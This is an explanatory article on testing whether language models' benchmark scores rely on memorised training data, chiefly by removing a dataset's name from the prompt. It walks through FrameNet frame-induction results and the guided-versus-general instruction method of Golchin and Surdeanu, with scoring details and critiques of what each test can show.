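# Removing the name of a task or dataset from the prompt to test whether a language model relies on memorised training data

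## Contamination, recall and the idea of removing a name

A name-removal test is a quick check on whether a large language model's benchmark score depends on memorised training data. Many benchmarks for language analysis take their questions and answers from an older annotated dataset with a well-known name, and the prompt often includes that name. The tester deletes the name, leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged, runs the benchmark again and compares the two scores. A lower score suggests that the name was helping the model retrieve something it had memorised about the dataset. Researchers have treated an unchanged score as evidence that the name was not helping in this way. The strength of either inference depends on what the model could have memorised and how memorised material affects its answers.

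### From an annotated resource to a benchmark

FrameNet, a lexical database of English that the linguist Charles Fillmore founded in 1997, is a typical source of such benchmarks. Its basic idea is that a word calls up a type of situation, a "frame", together with the participants that belong to it. The frame Apply_heat, to take the example in NLTK's *Sample usage for framenet*, a manual page for a programming toolkit, has a Cook, some Food, a Container and a Heating_instrument, and the verbs fry, bake, boil and broil all evoke it. One verb can also evoke different frames in different sentences. Yano, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *FrameEOL*, a paper on sorting verbs by frame with language models, give this pair:

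- He lost the gold medal by just .02 points.
- He lost his gold medal at the restaurant.

The sentence about points evokes the frame Finish_competition, in which a contest ends and somebody wins, ties or loses. The sentence about the restaurant evokes Losing, in which an owner no longer has a possession.

Fillmore's *Border Conflicts* describes how FrameNet's staff produce such labels. They describe a frame and define its participants, then collect sentences containing the relevant words from a large corpus, mainly the British National Corpus. They select a sample that covers the ways each word combines with others, mark which phrase fills which role, and display the results as dictionary entries. This produces about 20 annotated examples for each sense of a word. The published sentences, labels, definitions and annotation guidelines together form a *resource*. Its *label inventory* is the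 fixed set of category names it uses, such as Finish_competition and Losing.

Turning a labelled resource into a benchmark takes little work. The maker selects labelled sentences, hides the labels, has the model supply them, and counts how often the model agrees with the human annotators. Yano and colleagues took the 82,610 examples in FrameNet 1.7 in which a verb evokes the frame, and had models group them by frame instead of naming the frame. Both naming and grouping are scored against the annotators' decisions, which had been on the open web for years before anyone trained the models.

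### How a resource reaches the training data

*Contamination* is the presence of a benchmark's items, labels or guidelines in a model's training text. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) found no unified definition in the field. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding and colleagues, 2024) counts only leakage of the evaluation data itself, which would exclude guidelines.

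A model's training data can include FrameNet's sentences as raw text without labels, since they come from a corpus that existed independently of the project. It can also include them with their labels, because FrameNet's own site offers browsable reports and a download of the data, and other sites republish parts of it. The *Finish_competition* page in PreMOn, a linked-data collection, gives the frame's definition followed directly by the sentence about the .02 points, with the word "Unbelievable" in front. One half of the running example is therefore published with its answer. PreMOn's *Losing* page illustrates its frame with a misplaced watch and a wedding ring that went missing during a card game, but does not include the medal in the restaurant.

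The guidelines are just as easy to find. *FrameNet II* (Ruppenhofer, Ellsworth and colleagues, 2006) is a handbook that describes the annotators' practices, with separate sections for verbs, nouns and adjectives, and a university site hosts an open copy. Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023) point out in *NLP Evaluation in trouble* that guidelines are often public even when the annotated data costs money.

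Other material discusses or reuses the label inventory for some other purpose. The University of Colorado's *lose v*, an entry on the senses of the verb, lists "The Red Sox have lost the last five games" under Finish_competition. A wiki at CSC, in Finland, sets English sentences with "lost" beside their Finnish translations and the role names owner and possession. A dataset on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, pairs definitions of frames with dictionary glosses in its own test questions. Its definition of Losing_track_of_theme begins "This frames describes", the same grammatical error found on PreMOn's page for that frame, which shows that the two share a source. A developer who removed FrameNet's own site from the training text would still have left that row of the dataset in.

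Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, say that public benchmarks normally become contaminated because people soon copy them into repositories, forums and derivative datasets. Even a benchmark with restricted access can leak, for example when a developer trains a new model on the output of an older one. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) also lists blog posts, teaching materials and developers who deliberately include test items in training data to improve their leaderboard rank.

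*Benchmark Data Contamination of Large Language Models* (Xu, Guan and colleagues, 2024) ranks contamination by severity. The mildest level is content on the same topic or from the same source, followed by information about the benchmark, such as how often each label occurs, then test text without labels, and finally test text with labels. *DCR* (2025), a method for estimating contamination, uses the same ranking. More severe contamination is also easier to detect, because a labelled test item is an exact string that one can search for, while loose discussion of a label inventory has no fixed wording. None of this shows that a particular model trained on a particular page, and Yano and colleagues simply assumed that their models had learned FrameNet.

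### What the model may have stored

A model that labels both medal sentences correctly could be using its memory of particular items and their answers, its knowledge of the labels and their definitions, or its general knowledge of English.

A model that had stored the PreMOn page could label the sentence about points from item memory, without analysing what happened to the medal. The stored entry has no sentence matching the one about the restaurant, but its definition includes the possibility that an owner has "unintentionally misplaced" a possession. A model that had stored the definition could apply it to a sentence it had never seen. A person who has never heard of FrameNet can also see that only one of the two sentences involves a rival. In February 2025, Yano and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether there was an opponent in the scene each sentence describes. It tended to answer yes for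 the points and no for the restaurant. The question mentions no frame, so general knowledge of English is the natural explanation, but not a certain one, because the sentence about points appears on the web next to a definition containing the word "Opponent".

A competent English speaker could not easily produce the exact label "Finish_competition" from general knowledge of the language, and might just as well say "defeat" or "losing a contest". Any benchmark that scores exact labels therefore rewards familiarity with the set of labels as well as comprehension. *FrameBench* (2026), a benchmark built on frame semantics, avoids such tasks and tests more directly whether a model distinguishes the events that one verb can describe.

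Whether stored knowledge makes a score misleading depends on what the score is supposed to show. If it is supposed to show how accurately the model will label new sentences, item memory makes it misleading, because such memory can raise accuracy on the test sentences but not on new ones. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite evidence of such a gap outside FrameNet, a comparison in which accuracy fell by up to 13% when researchers replaced GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, with a non-public set made to mirror it. Knowledge of the inventory doesn't make the score misleading in this way, since it would help with new sentences as much as with old ones. It would also be useful in an assistant for FrameNet's own annotators.

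The position changes if the claim is that the model can find frames without having learned FrameNet. Yano and colleagues say this ability is useful because new concepts come up, such as "streaming" in the sense of watching online video, and because fields such as medicine or cooking may need their own frames at a different level of detail. No inventory of such frames exists for a model to have learned. A model that relied on FrameNet's inventory could score well on FrameNet, even without having memorised any test sentences, and do much worse on hospital records.

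Researchers disagree about how much of this counts as contamination. Sainz and colleagues include exposure to guidelines, and warn that a model that has seen them has an advantage when it gets few or no examples. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, instead class familiarity with guidelines as "prior task understanding", alongside training on a related dataset. They don't count exposure to unlabelled test sentences as contamination either. The disagreement is partly about terminology, since they grant that prior task understanding may break the assumption behind a claim of zero-shot performance. They argue that seeing labels such as 0 and 1 in advance may be harmless, but that disclosing labels that carry meaning on their own is contamination. "Losing" carries such meaning, so disclosing it would count as contamination by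 this standard.

### Exposure and recall

*Exposure* is whether, and how often, a model trained on a given item. *Recall* is the model's use at test time of what it stored about a resource. Exposure does not always lead to recall. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which models memorised contaminated data but did not always exploit it.

In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured the effect of exposure directly. Singh constructed 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four possible answers, and set the correct one by an arbitrary private association that no model could work out from the task. Singh then trained one add-on module on the associations for half the tasks in each programming domain and a second module on those for the other half, so every task had an exposed and an unexposed result. Unexposed accuracy stayed near the 25% expected from guessing. Exposure raised it by 3.22 to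 10.66 percentage points, depending on the model and the kind of task. These sizes reflect Singh's settings, and a commercial model with unknown exposure could gain more or less. But the experiment establishes that exposure can cause a gain, and that showing a model saw a task does not show that its score depends on having seen it.

It is even harder to tell whether a model has memorised specific test items or is familiar with the task in general. Palavalli and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large, a small, older model, extra training on test data. It often did no better than after extra training on other examples of the same kind, so a higher score alone would not have shown which data the model had seen.

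### Prompts, demonstrations, zero-shot use and fine-tuning

A prompt is the text that the tester gives the model to continue. Yano and colleagues used the template *The FrameNet frame evoked by "[verb]" in "[sentence]" is*, so that a frame name would be the natural next word. "FrameNet" is the *task-naming term*, the word that names the resource, dataset or task. A *cue* is anything in the prompt, including this term, that could lead the model to stored knowledge of the resource.

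A *demonstration* is a solved example placed before the item that the model has to answer. One of Yano and colleagues' demonstrations contains the verb "wear", a sentence about a man in a white nightcap, and the answer, Wearing. Demonstrations do not change the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

*Zero-shot* use means prompting a model without demonstrations and without having trained it on the task. Testers can be sure that the prompt contains no demonstrations, but they usually can't be sure that the model wasn't trained on the task. For example, OpenAI disclosed that it had included part of GSM8K's training set in GPT-4's training data. Sainz and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's results on GSM8K could not count as zero-shot, even though nobody had alleged that the training data included the test questions.

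*Fine-tuning* means training an already trained model further on examples of the task. It changes the model's weights and can teach it a resource's labels openly, as part of the experiment.

### Why outsiders test behaviour

Searching the training data would be the direct way to check whether a model has seen a task or dataset, but few outsiders can do it. Sainz and colleagues observed in 2023 that the best models were commercial products whose makers kept the training data secret, and *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) still describes closed models this way. Open training data may run to trillions of words and word fragments, and searching for exact strings misses paraphrases.

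The alternative is to infer contamination from the model's behaviour. Ravaut and colleagues sort the methods by the access they require. Some need the model's weights, others the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and "black-box" methods only its output text. A name-removal test can run on output text alone and needs only one more pass through the benchmark, which no doubt explains much of its appeal. The drawback is that behaviour is ambiguous. As Singh notes, even when a model reproduces an answer word for word, it is unclear whether it was right because of prior access or general ability.

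### The argument behind the test

The reasoning is a conditional argument. Let R be the claim that recall of the resource raises the model's score under the full prompt, N the claim that this recall depends on the name, and F a fall in the score once the name is gone. If R and N are both true, F should follow, as long as nothing else about the shorter prompt pushes the score up. Now suppose that the score does not fall:

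(R and N) → F  
not F  
therefore: not R, or not N

The tester may conclude that either the model did not benefit from recall or recall reached the answer without the name. Yano and colleagues, who deleted "FrameNet" from their template, made a stronger claim. They wrote that comparable performance without the term would "rule out the possibility" that the model was solving the task with FrameNet information from its training. This conclusion, "not R", follows only if N is also true, meaning that the name is the route by which stored knowledge reaches the answer. They did not state this premise or test it separately.

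Even in the running example, removing the name may not remove every cue to the dataset. Without "FrameNet", the template still contains "frame evoked by", a phrase from frame semantics. The sentence about the .02 points is also a cue, because a model that had memorised the published entry could continue from the sentence to its label without seeing the dataset's name.

A fall in the score shows that the name mattered, but it indicates recall only if the name did nothing besides leading the model to stored knowledge. Even then, the fall could come from recall of the label inventory rather than of test items. The name "FrameNet" also indicates which sense of "frame" is meant and what form the answer should take. Without it, a model that understands what happened to both medals might answer "a sports event" where the answer key has Finish_competition, and get no credit.

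## Removing the word "FrameNet": the test step by step

Yano and colleagues used a grouping task called *frame induction*, which does not require exact labels. A model could score well by treating every lost contest as "a sports event", as long as it did so consistently.

Removing the word "FrameNet" from the prompt was a side experiment. The main experiment tested whether large language models, which predict the next word, can sort verbs better than BERT and similar models, which are older, much smaller and learn by filling in blanked-out words. Both experiments used the same sorting and scoring procedure, which affects how far a score can fall.

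### From a sentence to an embedding

For every test sentence, Yano and colleagues filled in their template and took the model's *embedding* at the last word, "is", without letting the model write the frame's name. This embedding is the list of numbers that the model's final layer computes at that point, which the model would normally use to choose the next word. Two sentences that call for the same frame name should therefore produce similar embeddings. The idea came from PromptEOL, an earlier method that prompts a model for the meaning of a whole sentence in one word and takes the embedding at the same point.

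In this version of the test, the tester has to read the model's internal numbers as well as its output text. Yano and colleagues therefore used two models with downloadable weights: Google's Gemma 3 12B, with about 12 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with about 8 billion.

### From embeddings to groups

Yamada, Sasano and Takeda (2021), in *Semantic Frame Induction using Masked Word Embeddings and Two-Step Clustering*, illustrate the sorting task with four FrameNet sentences:

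- A (Getting): You may get more money from the basic pension.
- B (Getting): We have acquired more than 100 works.
- C (Arriving): We'll not get there before the rain comes.
- D (Transition_to_state): The problem continued to get worse.

A correct sorting puts A and B together and leaves C and D each in its own group. This requires separating three uses of "get" and recognising that one of them matches "acquire".

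Yano and colleagues grouped the embeddings in two ways. *One-step clustering* starts with every sentence in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups, as measured by the average distance between their members. Yamada and colleagues introduced *two-step clustering* to stop outlying sentences from scattering a single verb over too many groups. It first groups each verb's sentences separately, then merges the resulting groups across verbs. In the example, the first step would split the "get" sentences into three groups, and the second would join one of them to the "acquire" group.

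Both methods need a rule for when to stop merging. Yano and colleagues took the rule from a *development set*, a labelled part of FrameNet that they kept apart from the test sentences. For one-step clustering, they merged the development sentences until there were as many groups as frames, then used the distance at the last merge as the threshold for the test sentences. For two-step clustering, they used the development set to set a limit on the number of groups per verb and a threshold for the later merging. Even a model without any training on the task therefore got some help from FrameNet's labels on how finely to divide the sentences.

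### The B-cubed F-score

The score compares the machine's groups with the annotators' frames, one sentence at a time. *Towards a Fully Unsupervised Framework for Intent Induction in Customer Support Dialogues* (2023) gives the usual definition. The *B-cubed precision* of a sentence is the share of its group that has the same correct label, counting the sentence itself. Its *B-cubed recall* is the share of all sentences with that label that are in its group. (This "recall" has nothing to do with recall from memory.) Overall precision and recall are averages over all sentences.

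Suppose that a model simply groups the four sentences by verb, with A, C and D together and B alone.

| Sentence | Machine's group | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, get more money | A, C, D | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| B, acquired | B | 1 | 1/2 |
| C, get there | A, C, D | 1/3 | 1 |
| D, get worse | A, C, D | 1/3 | 1 |
| Average | | 1/2 | 3/4 |

The F-score is the harmonic mean of the two averages:

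F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.5 × 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.6

Yano and colleagues multiply scores by 100, so this sorting would get 60.

*Pointwise Metrics for Clustering Evaluation* (2024) interprets one minus precision as the rate of over-merging and one minus recall as the rate of under-merging. A model that put all four sentences into one group would have perfect recall but a precision of only 3/8, for an F-score of about 55. That score is high for a useless sorting because the example is so small. With hundreds of frames, a single group would have a precision close to zero, and so would the F-score, since it is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

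### The data and the three settings

Yano and colleagues divided their FrameNet examples, which cover 2,492 verbs and 642 frames, into three parts of similar size. They used one part each for training, development and testing, then rotated the roles and averaged the three results. All examples of a verb went into the same part, so fine-tuning never included a test verb, though it included many of the test frames through other verbs. On average, a test part contained 434.3 frames, of which 135.3, or 31%, did not occur in the training part.

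They removed the name in three settings.

*No training.* The model gets the template and the test sentence, and nothing else.

Yano and colleagues drew twenty demonstrations at random from the training part. Each one uses the same template and ends with the correct frame name, such as Text_creation for a sentence about typing or Change_posture for one about kneeling. The full prompt therefore contains the word "FrameNet" 21 times. They ran each experiment with demonstrations four times, using different random draws.

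*Fine-tuning.* The model trains on about 27,536 labelled examples. Training works on three sentences at a time: an anchor, a positive example that evokes the same frame, and a negative example that evokes a different one. The loss for the three is

L = max(D(anchor, positive) − D(anchor, negative) + m, 0)

where D is the distance between two embeddings and m is a margin. The loss reaches zero only when the negative example is farther from the anchor than the positive one by at least m. Take the medal lost by .02 points as the anchor, another lost contest as the positive example and the medal lost at the restaurant as the negative one. If the distances were 0.8 and 0.9 and the margin 0.2, the loss would be 0.1, and training would adjust the model to draw the two contests together and push the restaurant away. Yano and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, just under 0.3% of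 each model's total. This took 20 hours for Gemma and 12 for Llama on a single graphics processor.

Fine-tuning therefore teaches the model which sentences belong together without ever asking it to produce a label, whereas the demonstrations do show it labels.

### The results

The shorter template is *The frame evoked by "[verb]" in "[sentence]" is*. The table gives the F-scores with and without the name.

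| Model | Setting | One-step, with | One-step, without | Change | Two-step, with | Two-step, without | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | No training | 16.0 | 13.5 | −2.5 | 45.4 | 43.9 | −1.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 20 demonstrations | 59.7 | 59.6 | −0.1 | 59.2 | 59.5 | +0.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Fine-tuning | 71.9 | 71.2 | −0.7 | 70.6 | 70.8 | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No training | 28.4 | 8.8 | −19.6 | 46.0 | 35.9 | −10.1 |
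| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 demonstrations | 58.3 | 58.2 | −0.1 | 56.7 | 55.8 | −0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuning | 70.8 | 70.5 | −0.3 | 70.9 | 70.4 | −0.5 |

One figure here differs from the preprint, which gives Gemma's change from 16.0 to 13.5 as −1.5 instead of −2.5. The 16.0 also appears in the main results, so the error must be in either the 13.5 or the subtraction. The other eleven differences are correct, and the argument does not depend on this one.

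With demonstrations or fine-tuning, removing the name made almost no difference. Six of the eight scores fell and two rose, and the average change was about a quarter of a point. *Semantic Frame Induction from a Real-World Corpus* (Tsujimoto, Yamada and Sasano, 2025) gives a rough idea of how much such scores vary. It reports standard deviations of 0.4 to 2.8 points for BERT across the parts of a similar three-way division of FrameNet. The comparison is imperfect because the scores with and without the name come from the same test sentences, so a hard part would lower both. Yano and colleagues give no measure of uncertainty for the differences, but changes this small would matter little even if they were real.

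Without training, Gemma's scores fell only a little, but Llama lost more than two thirds of its one-step score and over a fifth of its two-step score. Yano and colleagues note that the effect in this setting "varies by model" but do not discuss it further, although this setting produced the only large effect in the experiment.

### Two readings of Llama's fall

One explanation is that the name triggered stored knowledge of FrameNet. The word "FrameNet" in the prompt may have made an untrained Llama more likely to continue with one of FrameNet's own labels, such as "Losing" for sentences about misplaced possessions or "Finish_competition" for sentences about contests. The embeddings would then have grouped partly by FrameNet's categories. Removing the name would make those labels less likely and the grouping worse.

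Tsujimoto and colleagues found that 90.2% of FrameNet's verb annotations date from 2008 or earlier, so both models could easily have learned the inventory. Chundru, Poddar and colleagues (2025) found in *Do LLMs Encode Frame Semantics?* that language models can write coherent definitions of frames.

The other explanation is that the name only indicated what kind of answer to give. Without it, "The frame evoked by 'lost' in this sentence is" has many natural continuations, and a lot of them begin with "a" or "the". If an article is the most likely next word after every test sentence, the embeddings at "is" will largely reflect that shared prediction and resemble one another regardless of the verb. The word "FrameNet" makes a short, capitalised label more likely, and a label has to differ from one sentence to the next. This could help a model even if all it had learned about FrameNet was that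 its frames have short names, which is stored knowledge in a thin sense but contains no information about which verbs belong together.

The demonstrations bear on the choice between the two. With the name in the prompt, five demonstrations raised Llama's one-step score from 28.4 to 57.0 and Gemma's from 16.0 to 58.6. Fifteen more added only about a point. Five examples can show at most five of some 434 frames, so they can't have taught either model how to sort most of the test sentences, but they could easily have shown what an answer looks like. With 20 demonstrations to show this, Llama scored 58.2 without the name.

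This fits the format explanation well, but it doesn't rule out the other one. A label such as "Text_creation", with its underscore, could itself prompt a model to retrieve the stored FrameNet inventory, which would also explain why Llama recovered when given demonstrations. A prompt that described the expected answer in neutral words, without naming FrameNet, might have separated the two explanations, but Yano and colleagues did not report one.

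Results from *FrameBench*, the later benchmark by Yano and Sasano, also suggest that a low score does not necessarily mean a lack of knowledge. With its reasoning mode off, Alibaba's small model Qwen3.5-4B scored 81.1 on plain-language questions about what happens in a sentence, but only 45.5 on identifying the frame. With reasoning on, it scored 81.0 on identifying the frame. The weights were identical in both cases, so the model must already have had most of what it needed. This is at best an analogy for Llama, because the models and the task are different.

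### Low scores and the stopping rule

The untrained scores are poor even with the name. Yamada and colleagues tried a procedure that uses no model and puts all sentences with the same verb into one group. It scored 48.7 on their own selection of FrameNet sentences, higher than any untrained score in the table, though the comparison is only approximate because they kept only verb senses with at least 20 examples. It isn't surprising that the procedure does well, since most verbs in FrameNet evoke just one frame (about 70% of test verbs in the data of Yano and colleagues).

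Two-step clustering gives much higher untrained scores than one-step clustering, partly because its first step sorts each verb's sentences separately. It therefore uses information about which sentences share a verb, however uninformative the embeddings are, and removing the name from the prompt doesn't affect that information. One-step clustering relies entirely on the embeddings, and Llama's score fell nearly twice as much with that method.

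With the name in the prompt, untrained Gemma grouped far too many sentences together. The components of its F-score were a one-step precision of 9.1 and a recall of 66.7. Sentences evoking the same frame often ended up together, but in groups with many sentences that evoked other frames. The smallest Gemma model, with one billion parameters, had a precision of 3.0 and a recall of 88.8, as one would expect if most sentences had been put into a few enormous groups.

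The stopping rule allows such a collapse because its threshold is set to yield the right number of groups on the development set, with no limit on their size. If most embeddings are nearly alike and a few hundred are outliers, merging can leave the outliers in tiny groups and put nearly everything else into one. The number of groups would be about right, but the sorting would be almost worthless. A modest change in the embeddings could cause this and sharply lower a model's F-score.

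Yano and colleagues give only the F-score for the shorter prompt, so Llama's 8.8 can't be broken down in the same way. But a harmonic mean is never lower than the smaller of its two components, so either precision or recall must have been 8.8 or less. Heavy over-merging is the likelier cause, given how the other untrained models behaved. If so, the 19.6-point fall shows that the embeddings had stopped distinguishing most sentences, but it is a poor measure of how much knowledge of FrameNet the name had contributed.

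Such details can change the score a lot. Yamada and colleagues compared two merging rules for one-step clustering with BERT, giving both the correct number of groups. One rule scored 45.6, and the group-average rule, which Yano and colleagues later used, scored 34.9. The choice of rule alone made a difference of 10.7 points, slightly more than Llama's score fell under two-step clustering when "FrameNet" was removed from the prompt.

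Yano and colleagues set their thresholds on the development set, but do not state whether they reset them for the shorter prompt. Removing a word can shift all the distances between embeddings, so a threshold that suited the long prompt might merge far too much, or too little, under the short one. Resetting the threshold would remove this problem but not the risk of collapse.

Gemma's small fall is weak evidence that the name did little for it, because its one-step score was already so low that it had little room to drop. Two-step clustering allows a fairer comparison, because the two models started with similar scores, 45.4 and 46.0. Gemma lost 1.5 points there and Llama lost 10.1, so the models probably did respond to the name differently. The scores don't show whether this is because Llama had stored more of FrameNet or because Gemma depended less on the name to work out the form of its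 answer.

Untrained scores also do not rise with model size, though one might expect them to if they measured knowledge of English or FrameNet. With the name in the prompt, the four-billion-parameter Gemma scored 17.8 and 49.0 on the two kinds of clustering, slightly better than the version three times its size. Llama's three-billion-parameter version beat the larger one under two-step clustering, by 49.5 to 46.0, but not under one-step clustering.

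### What Yano and colleagues concluded

Yano and colleagues concluded from the small changes with demonstrations and fine-tuning that information about FrameNet does not leak directly from the training data through the use of the term "FrameNet". They then used the phrase "In other words" to introduce a broader conclusion, that a language model with enough labelled examples could do well at frame induction even if its original training data contained no FrameNet annotations or related content.

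In the settings with demonstrations or fine-tuning, the term "FrameNet" contributed less than one point in every case, which supports the narrow conclusion. That conclusion does not extend to the untrained Llama, where leakage through the term remains one of two possible explanations for a large fall in score. It also covers only one way a model could draw on stored knowledge.

The experiment does not directly test the wide conclusion, because Yano and colleagues changed the prompt but not the models' original training data. Every model they tested may have learned from FrameNet, whether or not the prompt named it. A direct test would need a model trained without FrameNet. Such a model is expensive to produce, and copies of FrameNet have spread so widely that it is hard to guarantee none were in the training data.

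Other results in the study make the wide conclusion more plausible. Fine-tuned on the same amount of FrameNet data, BERT and related models reached one-step scores of 64.3 to 67.9, compared with 71.9 for Gemma. They work from the verb and its sentence, with no prompt that mentions FrameNet. A much smaller model can therefore reach most of Gemma's score by learning from labelled examples, without being given the resource's name. The evidence is indirect, because the training data of these older models may also have contained FrameNet material.

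Yano and colleagues also tested their method on Japanese FrameNet, which has only 3,130 examples of verbs. On average, 110.7 of the 137.0 frames in a test part were absent from the training part. With 20 demonstrations, Llama scored 60.9 under one-step clustering, slightly higher than its English score. If the Japanese resource is rarer in training data than the English one, this result supports the same conclusion. But the Japanese prompt also contained the word "FrameNet", and they did not report a version without it. The model might also have applied English frames learned in training to the Japanese sentences.

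### Does leakage matter in a supervised study?

Before presenting any results, Yano and colleagues wrote that naming FrameNet in the prompt could count as "some sort of leakage", but that this was not a major issue because their study was supervised. They followed the fine-tuning approach of *Semantic Frame Induction with Deep Metric Learning* (2023), which defines the supervised version of the task as one where some of the verbs are annotated and the model uses those annotations to sort the rest. If the experimenter shows the model thousands of FrameNet labels anyway, it seems to matter less that the model had already seen some.

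This reply is reasonable for the frames that appear in the fine-tuning data, about 69% of those in an average test part, because fine-tuning explicitly teaches the model which sentences belong to them. The other 31% have no examples in the fine-tuning data, so a model that had already learned those frames from the web would have an advantage that did not come from fine-tuning. Yano and colleagues report one score for all frames together, so their results don't show whether the models did worse on the unseen ones.

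The reply is weaker for the demonstrations, because twenty examples can show at most 20 frames, under 5% of the frames in the average test part. For the other 414 or more, the model has to rely on general knowledge of English or on what it stored about FrameNet.

Leakage could also distort the study's main comparison. Gemma's best score was four points above the best result from BERT and its relatives under one-step clustering, and Llama's was 1.3 points above it under two-step clustering. Yano and colleagues attribute such gains to their method and to the capabilities of large language models. But Gemma and Llama are newer and far larger than most of the models they beat, and may have stored more of FrameNet, including many of the correct answers. Supervised training wouldn't remove that advantage, because both groups of models got the same labelled examples.

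## Dataset names as prompts for reproducing test items

About two years before the FrameNet experiment, Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, compared prompts with and without a dataset's name to find out whether a model had memorised the dataset. They showed the model the beginning of an item, asked it to write the rest, and measured how closely the result matched the real text instead of scoring the model on a task. A long word-for-word match is more direct evidence of memory than a correct label, which a model can often work out from general knowledge. But such a match doesn't show that memorisation raised the model's benchmark score.

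Golchin and Surdeanu tested the June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on seven datasets of reviews, news, summaries and sentence pairs. From each dataset, they drew ten random items from the training partition and ten from a test or validation partition, for a total of 14 partitions per model.

### The guided and general instructions

One of the datasets, WNLI, consists of sentence pairs about ambiguous pronouns. In one pair, the first text describes a dog that chased a cat up a tree and ends "It waited at the top." The second reads "The cat waited at the top." The label, "entailment", means the second follows from the first.

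The *guided instruction* named WNLI's validation split as the source of the first text, gave the label, and asked GPT-4 for the second sentence, which had to "exactly match the instance in the dataset." GPT-4 reproduced the sentence word for word.

The *general instruction* included the same text and label but did not name the dataset. GPT-4 had to write a second sentence whose logical relationship to the first fitted the label. This time it wrote a 15-word sentence in which the cat was "at the top of the tree after being chased by the ...".

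### Scoring the overlap

Golchin and Surdeanu scored each completion in two ways. *ROUGE-L* measures shared wording. If the real text has m words, the completion has n words, and L is the length of the longest sequence of words that occurs in both in the same order, gaps allowed, then

ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

The hidden sentence about the cat has six words, and the general completion shares five of them in order ("the cat … at the top"), so it scores 10/21, or 0.48, while the exact copy scores 1. The second measure, *BLEURT*, is a trained model that rates how close two texts are in meaning and how fluent the completion is.

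The first of Golchin and Surdeanu's two algorithms averages the scores over the ten items under each instruction and flags the partition as contaminated if the average is significantly higher under the guided instruction. They judged significance with a bootstrap test, which redraws ten results at random from the ten observed ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the averages. Repeating this 10,000 times shows how often the guided advantage disappears with a different draw.

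The second algorithm uses GPT-4 as a judge. The judging prompt contains one example of an exact match and three of near-exact matches, such as two differently worded sentences about Hotmail raising its storage to 250MB. The algorithm flags a partition if GPT-4 finds at least one exact match or two near-exact matches among the ten completions. It uses only guided completions and doesn't compare them with completions from a prompt that lacks the name.

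### What the accuracy figures measure

Two human experts read the same completions and applied the same rule of one exact or two near-exact matches. The table shows how often each method agreed with them.

| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Guided against general, ROUGE-L | 13 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Guided against general, BLEURT | 11 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| GPT-4 as judge, guided only | 14 of 14 | 13 of 14 |

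The BLEURT figure for GPT-4 may be too low by one, because the paper counts a result as significant despite listing its p-value as 0.075.

The judge's results, 92% to 100%, measure its agreement with people about whether a completion looks like a copy. Ravaut and colleagues describe them as accuracy in identifying contamination, but nobody outside OpenAI could check what the two models had trained on.

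The 13 out of 14 for GPT-3.5 is also less impressive than it looks, because a rule that always answered "not contaminated" would have done equally well. The experts flagged only one of that model's partitions, the test part of XSum, a collection of one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, and the GPT-4 judge flagged none. The result for GPT-4 means more, since the experts flagged seven of its partitions and the judge agreed with them on all 14.

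The comparison of the two instructions is the part that resembles a name-removal test, and it did badly on GPT-3.5. With ROUGE-L it flagged six partitions, none of which the experts had flagged, and missed the one that they had. Three rows of the raw ROUGE-L scores show how this happened:

| Model and partition | General | Guided | Significant rise? | Did experts find copies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
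| GPT-4, WNLI training | 0.26 | 0.59 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-3.5, WNLI training | 0.29 | 0.43 | Yes | No |
| GPT-3.5, XSum test | 0.18 | 0.23 | No | Yes |

Golchin and Surdeanu acknowledge that similarity can rise significantly even when no human would call the completions a match. Something about the guided instruction made GPT-3.5's sentences more similar to WNLI's without producing copies.

### Was the name the only difference?

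The two instructions differ in more than the name of the dataset and partition, although Golchin and Surdeanu argued that this was the only difference, so that "the improvement can only be explained by contamination". The guided instruction asks for an exact copy and, for reviews and news, also tells the model to rely solely on the item's original form. The general instruction instead explains how the label should shape the sentence.

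These differences can change the score even when the model has no memory of the item. Suppose a model has never seen the sentence about the cat, but the guided instruction leads it to write something short and plain. It might write "The cat was at the top." This shares five words in order with the six-word original and scores 10/12, or 0.83, compared with 0.48 for the longer sentence that GPT-4 wrote under the general instruction.

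Even GPT-4's exact match is weak evidence of memorisation here. A typical second sentence in WNLI repeats part of the first, with the pronoun replaced by one of the things it could refer to. A model that knew this pattern could turn "It waited at the top" into the right answer without having seen the item. When Golchin and Surdeanu gave GPT-4 the wrong label, "not entailment", it wrote "The dog waited at the top", which follows the same pattern. The name "WNLI" could have led GPT-4 to use this pattern, but that would be knowledge of the task's format, which Palavalli and colleagues class as prior task understanding.

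Near-exact matches raise a similar problem. The training split of RTE, another dataset of sentence pairs, counted as contaminated for GPT-4 on near-exact matches alone. In one example from Golchin and Surdeanu, the first sentence says that the actor Nicolas Cage's new son and Superman were both named Kal-el. The hidden second sentence was "Nicolas Cage's son is called Kal-el", and GPT-4 wrote "Nicolas Cage's new son is named Kal-el", which it could have inferred from the first sentence without having memorised the pair.

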